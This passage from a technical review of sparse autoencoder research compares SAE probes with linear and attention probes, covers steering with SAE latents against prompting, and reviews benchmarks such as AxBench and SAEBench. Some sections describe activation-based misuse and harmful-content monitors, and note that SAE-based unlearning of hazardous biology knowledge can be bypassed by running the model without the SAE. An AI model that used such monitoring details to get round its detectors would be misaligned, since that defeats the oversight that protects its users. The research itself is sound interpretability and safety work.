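An earlier experiment at Anthropic had been more favourable to SAEs. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024) reported preliminary work on detecting prompts about biological weapons. With max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, SAE probes did as well as linear probes or slightly better on synthetic prompts, but linear probes did slightly better on the "human" dataset.

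The SAE probe had its clearest advantage on synthetic prompts that had been translated into other languages or encoded in formats such as base64, where its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the linear probe. The "living room" latent failed on a similar change, but a probe that uses many latents can still work when one of them responds only to English. A classifier trained only on the SAE's reconstruction error did about as well as one trained on the latents, so much of the useful information was also in what the SAE had left out.

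Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. Bricken and colleagues had max-pooled the raw activations as well as the latents, taking the highest value of each over all tokens. A high value of a latent usually means that some pattern is present, but a high value of one coordinate of the residual stream may have no particular meaning. Combining the coordinates' maxima from different tokens can therefore destroy information.

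Their stronger baseline was an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. If *x*ₜ is the activation vector at token *t*, the probe's score is

*s* = Σₜ *a*ₜ(*v* · *x*ₜ), with *a*ₜ = exp(*q* · *x*ₜ) / Σᵤ exp(*q* · *x*ᵤ).

Training determines the vectors *q* and *v*. The first controls how much weight each token gets, and the second controls what each token contributes to the score. Suppose a text has three tokens, with *v* · *x*ₜ values of 0, 5 and −1 and *q* · *x*ₜ values of 0, 3 and 0. The middle token then gets about 91% of the weight, and the score is about 4.5. A probe that used only the last token would give a score of −1.

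The choice of baseline changed how often SAE probes won:

| SAE probes | Baselines | Share of datasets on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Last token or max-pooled | Last token or attention probe | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain from max-pooling therefore came from using the whole text, which a probe on raw activations can also do. SAE probes still won more often than they did with the last token alone. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and note that other studies with positive results on Gemma also compared SAE classifiers with last-token baselines. They caution that the baseline may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in their data, their classifiers and how they selected latents.

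### Newer designs did not make better probes

If reconstruction and sparsity were good proxies for usefulness, newer SAE designs should produce better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, from the ReLU SAE of October 2023 to the Matryoshka SAE of December 2024, all trained on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with about 16,000 latents. For each design, they trained probes on 16 latents and used the L0 that gave the best average AUROC. Newer designs did slightly better with ample, balanced data, but the improvement was small compared with the variation between SAEs and not statistically significant.

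Subhash and Josh conclude that reconstruction error may be a poor proxy for performance on downstream tasks, since it had improved at a given sparsity while probing had not. Sparsity was no better a guide, because among SAEs of the same width trained on Gemma 2 9B, the less sparse ones (those with a higher L0) made better probes. Width made little difference to probe quality.

### Would a perfect SAE have won?

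After their experiment, Smith and colleagues were no longer confident that even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on new data. Harmful intent may not be a simple function of a few concepts, especially since people disagree about what counts as harmful. An ideal SAE might also have latents for both the spurious patterns and the true ones, and the probe could not learn from the training data which to use.

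A commenter on Subhash and Josh's post made a related argument about complex concepts. If a class depends equally on 50 features, each with its own direction, a linear probe can add all 50 directions into one set of weights, but a probe on 16 latents has to leave out 34 of the features, even if every latent is perfect. The commenter also objected to using one layer for every task. If the model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, a linear probe can still combine many weak clues at the chosen layer, which a sparse probe cannot do. A reply accepted that this gave linear probes some advantage but doubted it made a big difference.

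Kantamneni and colleagues concede that probing is a proxy for usefulness, and that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. So a poor result doesn't prove that an SAE has missed the model's features. The result matters more to someone who wants a detector, because the SAE didn't isolate the concept they needed, whatever the reason. These results and others from the same period led DeepMind's team to give basic SAE research a lower priority.

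### SAE probes in production

Tillman and Mossing (2025) got a better result for SAEs at OpenAI in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*. They probed GPT-4o's activations for violence, harassment, wrong answers and the sentiment of film reviews, and found that max-pooled SAE probes did better than probes on raw activations. When more computing power is available, they recommended adding a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and probing the raw activations that follow.

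The SAE probes typically used 1,000 latents, so the result is not evidence that a few clean concepts are enough. The raw-activation probes either used only the last token or combined tokens by a fixed rule, so an attention probe might have closed the gap.

The internet company Rakuten uses SAE probes to find names, addresses and other personal data in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) reports that the two companies trained the probes on synthetic messages in English and Japanese, to avoid using customers' data, and then tested them on real messages. The SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations did, including attention probes.

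A much smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task found as much as the SAE probes when only exact matches counted, and more when partial matches also counted. In a separate test on synthetic data, SAE probes had no advantage when all the text was English. Goodfire suggests several reasons its results differ from earlier ones, including a larger difference between training and test data, an SAE with fewer latents, and the need to classify each token instead of the whole text. Goodfire also had a commercial interest in the outcome, but SAE probes did beat attention probes here on a job that a company needed done.

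Work on raw activations, rather than SAEs, informed Google's misuse detectors for Gemini. Kramár and colleagues credit the single-head attention probe to Kantamneni and colleagues, who had built it to test SAEs. The probe gave too many false alarms on long prompts, so Kramár and colleagues developed versions that use the highest-scoring token or stretch of text.

*Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* (Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) compared linear, attention and SAE probes on the written reasoning of language models. On one task, predicting whether a model would stop reasoning within the next 100 tokens, all three kinds of probe had an out-of-distribution AUROC above 0.90. No method was best across the seven main tasks. By the median out-of-distribution score, only attention probes and a classifier based on word frequencies were significantly better than chance.

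### Whether better directions would help

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, argue that linear probes have a weakness of their own, which appears when familiar concepts occur in new combinations. The earlier example of three features sharing two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose a probe has to detect whether the first feature's strength *z*₁ is above 0.5. Its training data contain the first feature with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. The probe *s* = *x*₁ + 0.58*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two neurons' activations, gives these scores:

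| Active features | Score | Correct value of *z*₁ |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | *z*₁ | *z*₁ |
| Second and third | −*z*₃ | 0 |
| First and third | *z*₁ − *z*₃ | *z*₁ |

With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies its training data perfectly. But if the first feature appears at strength 0.8 alongside the third at 0.6, the score is 0.2 and the probe misses the first feature. Given the three true directions, a search like the one Choi and colleagues used would recover both strengths exactly.

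In simulations with up to 10,000 concepts, such a search was right about 97% of the time on new combinations when it was given the true directions. When it had to learn them, it still beat the linear probe, 92% to 83%, with up to 500 concepts, but fell behind with many more. SAE probes had no consistent advantage at any size. Replacing a trained SAE's encoder with the search did not help much, because the SAE's directions were wrong. Choi and colleagues had blamed the encoder, but their method runs the search during training, so it can also change the directions.

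Barin-Pacela and colleagues then trained classifiers on real activations for eight text-classification datasets. Average test accuracy was:

| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE latents | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| Strengths found by search, with learned directions | 92.38% | 95.79% |

The search did better than the SAE on all eight Gemma datasets, but its average lead over raw activations was under 0.2 percentage points on both models. The training and test texts were of the same kind. Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public benchmark that holds back known combinations of concepts in natural language, so they could not test their method where they expect it to help most.

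## Do sparse autoencoders help to find and steer chosen concepts?

A probe only reads a model's activations, but each SAE latent also has a direction that researchers can use to change what the model writes. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues raised the activation of a single latent, which turned a model's answers towards the Golden Gate Bridge. The demonstration used one striking latent, but most users would start with a concept and need to find a latent for it.

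### Two ways to steer

Steering means changing a model's output by altering its activations along a chosen direction. In the simplest version, a program adds the same vector at every token:

*x*′ = *x* + α*d*,

where *x* is the activation vector at one layer, *d* is a direction of length one, and α is the strength. To steer with a latent, researchers take *d* from the SAE's decoder. Some researchers instead hold the latent at a fixed value α, which amounts to adding (α − *z*)*d*, where *z* is the latent's own activation on that token.

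A difference of means gives a steering direction without an SAE. Researchers collect some texts that contain the concept and some that do not, average the activations of each group, and subtract the second average from the first. If texts about baseball average (4, 1) and other texts average (1, 1), the difference is (3, 0), so steering towards baseball raises the first number and leaves the second unchanged. This takes little work once the examples exist, which makes it a natural baseline. An SAE has the advantage of needing no examples of the concept, because a user can search the descriptions of its latents and pick one that fits.

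### How AxBench scores steering

In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared these methods with prompting and fine-tuning on the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of two layers in each model, they sampled 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. A language model had written most of these descriptions, and each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

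In the steering test, the model answered ten ordinary instructions for each concept while a method steered it towards that concept. The researchers tried 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to choose the best one, and scored the method on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for whether it contained the concept (*c*), whether it related to the instruction (*i*), and how fluent it was (*f*). The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings,

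score = 3 / (1/*c* + 1/*i* + 1/*f*),

or zero if any rating is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, who later used the same scoring, give examples from their own steered models:

| Latent and instruction | Response | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "China"; suggest places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama | A guide to Beijing | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
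| "Alcohol"; how to say "good evening" in French | "Bonsoir", then a warning about drinking | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |

The guide to Beijing refers to China throughout, but it doesn't help someone visiting Alabama, so it gets a zero for instruction, which sharply lowers its overall score. This rule is sensible for a chatbot that still has to answer its users. With this rule, though, a low average may include a few good responses among many failures. If every success scored 1.5 and every failure 0, an average of 0.165 would mean about one success in nine.

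AxBench also tests detection, which is how well each method separates texts that contain a concept from texts that do not. These are averages over both models and all four layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
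| SAE, latent chosen with labelled data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | not tested |

In the prompting method for steering, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of extra weights. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, trains a single direction for both detection and steering. All the methods in the table learned from up to 144 examples per concept, except prompting and the SAE whose latent came from its description. The examples for each concept cost less than a cent to generate.

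Prompting scored more than five times as high as SAE steering. The gap between SAEs and the difference of means was much smaller. The difference of means beat the SAE on 58.7% of concepts, with ties counted as half a win.

### Why labelled data helped detection but not steering

The SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers used labelled examples to choose the latent, which closed about nine tenths of the gap to the difference of means. Because the SAE itself had not changed, much of its poor score came from the descriptions and the choice of latent. Wu and colleagues reach a similar view, noting that the descriptions often concern single tokens and miss more abstract ideas.

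The higher score is still weak evidence that the SAE has a latent for each concept. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. In the test data, GPT-4o-mini wrote the texts that contained each concept, while the Gemma models wrote the ordinary texts without it, so a method that learned from such examples could partly rely on differences in style. The test set also had harder examples, in which GPT-4o-mini used a related word in another sense, but a method could still use style to recognize the ordinary texts.

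Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, where the average score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Detection uses a latent's encoder weights and steering uses its decoder direction, so a latent can be good at one and bad at the other. The linear probe also performed differently on the two tasks, ranking among the best methods at detection and among the worst at steering.

A small example shows why a good detector can be a bad direction for steering. Suppose the first of two activations equals the strength of a concept plus some noise, and the second contains only the same noise. The best detector subtracts the second from the first to cancel the noise, so its direction is (1, −1). But the concept changes only the first activation, and steering along (1, −1) would also change the second. A difference of means between texts with and without the concept avoids this error and gives (1, 0)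 if the noise has the same average in both groups.

Integrated gradients did worse than guessing at detecting concepts, but the test was a poor fit for an attribution method. Wu and colleagues trained a small classifier to recognise each concept from the model's last layer, used integrated gradients to score each token's contribution to the classifier's answer, and took the highest score as the sign that the concept was present. Because they added up absolute values, a token that counted heavily against the concept could score as high as one that counted for it. The result shows that the size of an attribution is a bad detector of concepts, but not that the attributions were wrong about the classifier.

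### Choosing latents by what they do to the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. A description based on the texts that activate a latent captures what the latent responds to, which may differ from what the model writes when the latent's activation is increased. They measured these two properties separately.

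Both measures start from the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final output step directly to a latent's direction and lists the 20 tokens it favours most. The input score is the share of the latent's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", raise the latent sharply, and find the listed token that now ranks highest among possible next tokens. If it has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of *V* tokens, they compute

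(1 − *r*/*V*) *p*,

and subtract the same quantity for the unsteered model. A latent that makes one of its own tokens very likely scores close to 1. The calculation needs only one run of the model for each latent and no examples of the concept.

One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma model responded to the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. When the researchers raised its activation far enough to have any effect, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When the researchers raised its activation to a suitable strength, the model produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. Few latents scored high on both measures. High input scores were common in early layers and high output scores in later ones.

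Arad and colleagues then reran AxBench's steering test on Gemma-2-9B and kept only the latents with high output scores:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without the filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as AxBench reported | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, as AxBench reported | 1.075 | 1.072 |

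The reported two- to threefold improvement is measured against AxBench's published scores. Compared with the study's own unfiltered latents, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. At layer 31, most of the improvement over AxBench was present before filtering.

They suggest that a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge may explain the higher starting point. They also used a different judge model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and combined the ratings in a different order. AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's ratings, while they averaged each rating over five responses before taking the harmonic mean. Suppose one response has the concept but ignores the instruction, with ratings of 2, 0 and 2, and another follows the instruction without the concept, with ratings of 0, 2 and 2. Each scores 0 under AxBench's method. Averaging first gives 1, 1 and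 2, which has a harmonic mean of 1.2, even though neither response did what the user wanted. Averaging first can never lower a score, so it favours the rerun over the published results.

When the filter removes a latent, it also removes that latent's concept from the average, while AxBench's scores for other methods cover all 500 concepts. In a sample from every layer of the two Gemma models, a threshold of 0.01 already removed about 60% of latents. The filter helps identify which latents will steer well, but it doesn't help anyone steer a concept whose latent failed.

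Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, found no such gain from the output score when they tested it on Gemma-2-2B with AxBench's procedure. They caution that this doesn't refute the earlier result, because their model, judge, instructions and rule for choosing strengths all differed from those of Arad and colleagues. In their method, an AI agent investigates both what activates a latent and what the latent promotes. Selecting latents this way improved steering by 23.2% over using all of them, but the starting score was only 0.140. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) also reports a selection rule that beat the output score on three models.

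There is better evidence for distinguishing a latent's inputs from its outputs than for any particular filter. Liu, Li and colleagues had reliable descriptions of both for 215 latents, and 70.7% of these promoted something different from what activated them. One responded to tourism and promoted the names of destinations, such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responded to the word "progress" and promoted British forms such as "whilst".

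The effect of steering can also change with its strength. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in a small Qwen model that was most active on disclaimers, such as a chatbot saying it is an AI. Raising the latent to a moderate strength sometimes made the model answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and raising it further removed the disclaimers entirely. They found no other coherent changes of this kind among the 50 top-ranked latents. They attribute this to the fact that strengths high enough to change the model's style had already degraded its text, so the search does not show that such changes are rare. Common checks for repetitive or overlong text also failed to flag some steered outputs whose vocabulary was only a third as varied as normal, so a researcher who relied on those checks could mistake damaged text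 for successful steering.

### Better labels for the latents

Jørgensen and Hansen also described latents by what activates them, but used labels from people instead of the language model's descriptions. They took posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag their own questions with topics such as "baseball". For each pair of latent and tag, they measured how well they could predict the tag from the share of a post's words and word pieces that activated the latent. They dropped tags that were rare and latents that had very low output scores, and kept the 50 best-matched pairs.

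On Gemma-2-9B, the tags from several forums gave steering scores close to the one AxBench had reported for LoRA, but prompting still did better. On the concept rating alone, the gap between SAEs and prompting mostly closed, so the selected latents usually brought up the topic their tags named. The remaining gap came largely from fluency and instruction following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes it less useful in a product than in research. They also consider prompting a hard baseline, because developers train chat models to follow prompts.

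The comparison with LoRA is inexact because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. Prompting scored higher when the researchers switched to the tags, perhaps because the model understood these simpler labels better. LoRA might have scored higher too, but they did not retrain it.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose a separate strength for each latent, whereas they say AxBench used one strength for every latent. But Wu and colleagues write in the AxBench paper that they chose the strength separately for each method and concept, so choosing a strength for each latent is unlikely to explain the improvement. The two studies did differ in the strengths they tried and in how they applied them. Jørgensen and Hansen held each latent at a fixed value, which had worked worse than adding its direction in AxBench's own comparison.

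Better descriptions explain only part of the difference. A random sample of 100 latents with their published descriptions scored about as poorly as AxBench had found. The latents that Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones, even with their published descriptions and without the output-score filter. Their procedure therefore found latents that were easier to steer with, as well as better descriptions of them.

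AxBench starts with a concept and tests whether its latent can steer the model, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start with all the latents and tags and keep the pairs that match best. Their average score can therefore be high even if most tags have no good latent. Imagine a forum with 1,000 tags, of which 50 have latents that score 0.6 and the other 950 have latents that score 0.1. The 50 best pairs would average 0.6, but a user who picked a tag at random could expect only 0.125. The experiment shows that good steering latents exist and that labelled text can help to find them, but not that an SAE has one for every concept a user might want. Whether such latents exist may also depend on the model or the SAE, since Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the SAEs they tried.

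AxBench has a milder form of the same limitation. Its concepts came from the descriptions of SAE latents, so it includes only concepts that those descriptions mention. A list of concepts written by people who had not seen the descriptions would be a harder test of an SAE's coverage.

The judge may also have given some zeros wrongly. When a model steered with a "cavalry" latent had to reword "The chicken is ready to eat", it began writing about a horse, and the judge gave it 0 for the concept. A "Spain" latent made the model write a comment in Spanish inside a block of code, which also got 0. Such decisions may lower the scores of latents more than those of prompting, because a prompt names the concept while a latent may only bring up something related to it. In a small trial with Danish students, Jørgensen and Hansen found that people were more generous than the AI judge on some ratings,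 but they found no clear evidence that the judge favoured one method.

### Steering with many latents

Several studies from 2026 steer with a set of latents instead of a single one. Researchers usually run the SAE on texts with and without the desired behaviour, keep the latents whose activations differ most, and combine their directions into one vector. This resembles a difference of means, except that the SAE filters out the parts of the difference that seem irrelevant.

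Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, compared four such methods with a difference of means. When they steered the sentiment of Llama-2-7B's output, the difference of means succeeded 45.0% of the time and the best SAE method 65.6%, which rose to 66.9% when they added latents with similar directions. But on a task about conflicting knowledge, no SAE method beat the difference of means on Gemma-2-2B. They also replaced half of the 100 top-ranked latents with random ones from further down the ranking, and some of the new sets steered better than the original 100. The statistics that researchers use to rank latents are therefore an imperfect guide to steering, as detection scores were in AxBench.

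*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) used AxBench's three ratings to test steering towards six levels of thinking, from remembering to creating. Its optimised sparse latents scored highest on five of the six, but sometimes only slightly above a dense alternative, as with 1.399 against 1.389. On "understand", the sparse latents scored 0.950, the dense alternative 0.907 and a difference of means 0.752.

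One of these methods beat prompting in its own paper's test. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, asked models to write a question about a topic and steered them towards one of seven types, such as questions about causes or alternatives. On Gemma-2-9B, vectors built from 100 latents produced the intended type more often than a prompt did for five of the seven types. Morise reports the best result over a range of strengths for each type, which gives steering some advantage because a prompt has no strength to adjust. The method also learned from between 10,000 and 16,000 examples of each type.

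These results make SAEs look more useful for steering than AxBench did, but the user now needs labelled examples, which an SAE was supposed to make unnecessary. A vector built from 100 latents is also harder to understand than a single latent with a short description.

### Suppressing knowledge

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, also used latents to try to suppress hazardous biological knowledge in two small Gemma models. Setting a relevant latent to zero had no noticeable effect, so they forced it to a negative value whenever it became active. With a single latent, this made the model fail some of the questions it had previously answered correctly, with few side effects. Using several latents suppressed more knowledge, but the side effects were similar to or larger than those of an existing fine-tuning method. The SAE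 method did more harm than fine-tuning to the model's answers on unrelated subjects, but less to its predictions of ordinary text. It changes only the activations, so the knowledge stays in the weights, and anyone who can run the model without the SAE can still access it.

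## Do autoencoders with better scores do better work?

The comparisons with linear probes and prompting tested whether SAEs beat other methods. Researchers who design SAEs also need to know whether SAEs with better scores are more useful, because they use the scores to choose between designs. These are separate questions, since prompting could beat every SAE at steering even if the scores ranked the SAEs perfectly by how well they steer. Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant improvement in probing across eight successive designs, but probing is only one use of an SAE.

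### Eight measures for more than 200 autoencoders

For SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs on one layer of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs covered seven designs, three sizes from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. The researchers graded them on eight measures in four groups:

| Group | Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstruction |
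| Interpretability | Autointerpretability | How well a description predicts when a latent is active |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Whether one latent, or a few, can identify a known concept |
| Concept detection | Feature absorption | Whether a general latent stays off where a more specific one is active |
| Concept separation | Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether turning off a few latents removes an unwanted cue from a classifier |
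| Concept separation | Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether turning off one concept's latents harms only that concept's classifier |
| Concept separation | RAVEL | Whether an edit can change one fact and leave others alone |
| Concept separation | Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes hazardous knowledge and little else |

For SCR, the researchers train a classifier on biographies in which profession and gender always go together, so it can rely on either one. They turn off the latents most associated with gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions in balanced data. TPP uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. If turning off the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse classifier's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the other classifiers' accuracy by an average of 2, the score is 0.08.

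Matryoshka SAEs scored best on five of the eight measures (absorption, sparse probing, RAVEL, SCR and TPP) at L0 values between 40 and 200. But they ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss recovered when L0 was below 100. A researcher comparing designs by the usual reconstruction-sparsity curve would have rejected the one that did best on most of the other measures.

For most designs, adding latents also improved the older scores but made it harder to isolate a concept in a few latents. Between 4,000 and 65,000 latents, loss-recovered and autointerpretability scores generally improved for every design. Absorption got worse for every design, and SCR scores fell for most. For Matryoshka SAEs, however, absorption worsened only slightly and SCR scores generally rose.

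The advantage of Matryoshka SAEs often disappeared at L0 values above 200, and on SCR it did not appear in Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents professions and similar concepts too weakly for the test to work. The best L0 also depended on the measure. Lower values often helped autointerpretability, while higher ones improved reconstruction and the RAVEL and TPP scores, and reduced absorption. The researchers therefore chose not to combine the eight measures into one score, since any weighting would be arbitrary.

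### How the Matryoshka design works

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, set out to stop absorption by changing the training objective. They put the latents in a fixed order and require the SAE to rebuild the activations several times, using more of the latents each time. If *x̂*ₘ is the reconstruction from the first *m* latents alone, training minimises

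Σₘ ‖*x* − *x̂*ₘ‖².

In the main experiment, *m* took the values 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the input reasonably well on their own, so they tend to learn general concepts. Later latents can add detail.

The earlier example of absorption shows why this helps. In that example, the word "pig" produces the activations *a* + *p* ("animal" plus "pig"). Suppose the "animal" latent is in the first group and the "pig" latent is in a later one. If "animal" is active on pigs, the first group reconstructs *a* and misses only *p*, so its squared error is 1. If absorption has turned "animal" off for pigs, the first group reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. Training therefore favours an "animal" latent that stays active on pigs.

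The nested groups improved the latents but slightly worsened reconstruction. At an L0 of 40, Matryoshka SAEs explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK SAEs. Bussmann and colleagues measured absorption by checking whether latents for a word's first letter failed to activate on some words starting with that letter. The absorption rate was 0.05 for Matryoshka SAEs and 0.49 for BatchTopK SAEs. Autointerpretability scores were about the same for both designs, so neither of the older kinds of score reflected the drop in absorption. Matryoshka SAEs took about 50% longer to train.

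The design was meant to remove absorption, so this result shows that it works as intended. The result is weaker evidence that the design would help someone with a practical task. The two papers are also not independent, because Bussmann and colleagues used SAEBench's tests, and Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both papers.

### Do SAEs with better descriptions steer better?

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* directly compared SAEs' interpretability scores with their usefulness for steering language models. Its researchers trained 90 SAEs, one for each combination of three language models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE on SAEBench's autointerpretability test and rated its steering with AxBench's three ratings, then checked whether the two measures ranked the SAEs alike.

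They used Kendall's coefficient, which compares every possible pair of SAEs. A pair is concordant if the SAE with the higher autointerpretability score also steers better, and discordant if it steers worse. Ignoring ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

The coefficient τ is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on half the pairs, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. The concordant and discordant shares add up to one, so the concordant share is (1 + τ) / 2.

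Across all 90 SAEs, τ was about 0.30, so the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The 95% confidence interval for τ was 0.16 to 0.42, which corresponds to 58% to 71% of pairs. Autointerpretability scores therefore help somewhat in choosing between SAEs for steering, but they would lead to the wrong choice about a third of the time.

The relationship was strongest among the sparsest SAEs:

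| Approximate L0 | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% |

Each row compares only 15 SAEs, and only the result at an L0 of 50 is clearly beyond chance. The negative values are therefore weak evidence that interpretability harms steering. The average over the six rows is 0.17, and its confidence interval includes zero. Part of the overall 0.30 may come from sparsity, if sparser SAEs tend to be both easier to describe and better at steering.

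To find latents that steer well, the researchers then raised one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. Keeping only the latents with the largest changes at least doubled the average steering score on all three models. On Gemma-2-9B, it rose from 0.142 to 0.289. After this selection, τ was −0.07, so the more interpretable SAE had the higher steering score in only about 47% of pairs.

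This last coefficient compares interpretability with the percentage gain in steering score from selection. If selection raises one SAE's score from 0.10 to 0.30 and another's from 0.20 to 0.40, the first gains 200% and the second 100%, but the second still steers better. The near-zero coefficient means that interpretability did not predict which SAEs would gain most from selection, but more interpretable SAEs may still have steered better afterwards.

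The relationship is weak partly because autointerpretability scores depend only on an SAE's encoder, while steering uses its decoder. Chanin showed this by shuffling the decoder directions of a Gemma SAE, giving each latent another latent's direction. The autointerpretability score stayed at 0.790, even though the latents' descriptions no longer matched their directions. The RAVEL score, which depends on the decoder, fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

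### An audit of the measures

Comparisons between SAEs are only as reliable as the measures they use. Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited its measures of overall quality in 2026. The audit included sae-probes, a version of sparse probing that uses Kantamneni and colleagues' 113 datasets instead of SAEBench's original five.

The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, two SAEs tested once each have to differ by about 3.9*s* before the gap is unlikely to be noise. These are some of the results for a Gemma SAE with about 65,000 latents:

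| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Autointerpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents turned off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents turned off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

One SAE could have almost twice the TPP score of another, and the difference could still be noise. The thresholds also don't account for random variation between training runs of the same design.

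To check validity, Chanin also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. The data, from *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), combines 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Many features form hierarchies, in which a specific feature, such as "pig", appears only with its more general parent, such as "animal". Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each and compared their scores with how closely their latents' directions matched the true features.

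Sparse probing did fairly well. When the task was to detect a single common feature, its rank correlation with the true quality was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. With 16 latents the correlation fell to 0.49, because nearly every SAE was more than 99% accurate, which left too little difference to rank them by. TPP had a correlation of about zero when Chanin turned off ten latents. SCR had a correlation of 0.65 with ten latents but −0.64 with 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even with ten latents, 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher on SCR than an artificial SAE that contained the true features and activated them perfectly. Chanin could not test autointerpretability or RAVEL this way, because both need real language.

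Chanin also tracked the scores of four SAEs as they trained on 1.5 billion tokens. Reconstruction, sae-probes and autointerpretability improved. TPP declined for all four SAEs when the test turned off 50 or more latents, and SCR declined for both BatchTopK SAEs even when the test turned off only ten. Chanin takes such a decline as a sign that a measure is responding to something other than quality. This assumes that longer training makes an SAE better for every purpose, which may be untrue if absorption grows during training. But growing absorption can't explain the perfect SAE's poor SCR score, and Chanin advises researchers to stop using both SCR and TPP.

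Most design work involves smaller differences than those between BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many smaller nested groups each training step used, from one to four, each with three random seeds. For each score, Chanin calculated the shares of variation due to the design, the seed, and fluctuations during training. The design accounted for more than a fifth of the variation in only seven of 34 scores. Noise alone would exceed that threshold less than once in 1,000 tries.

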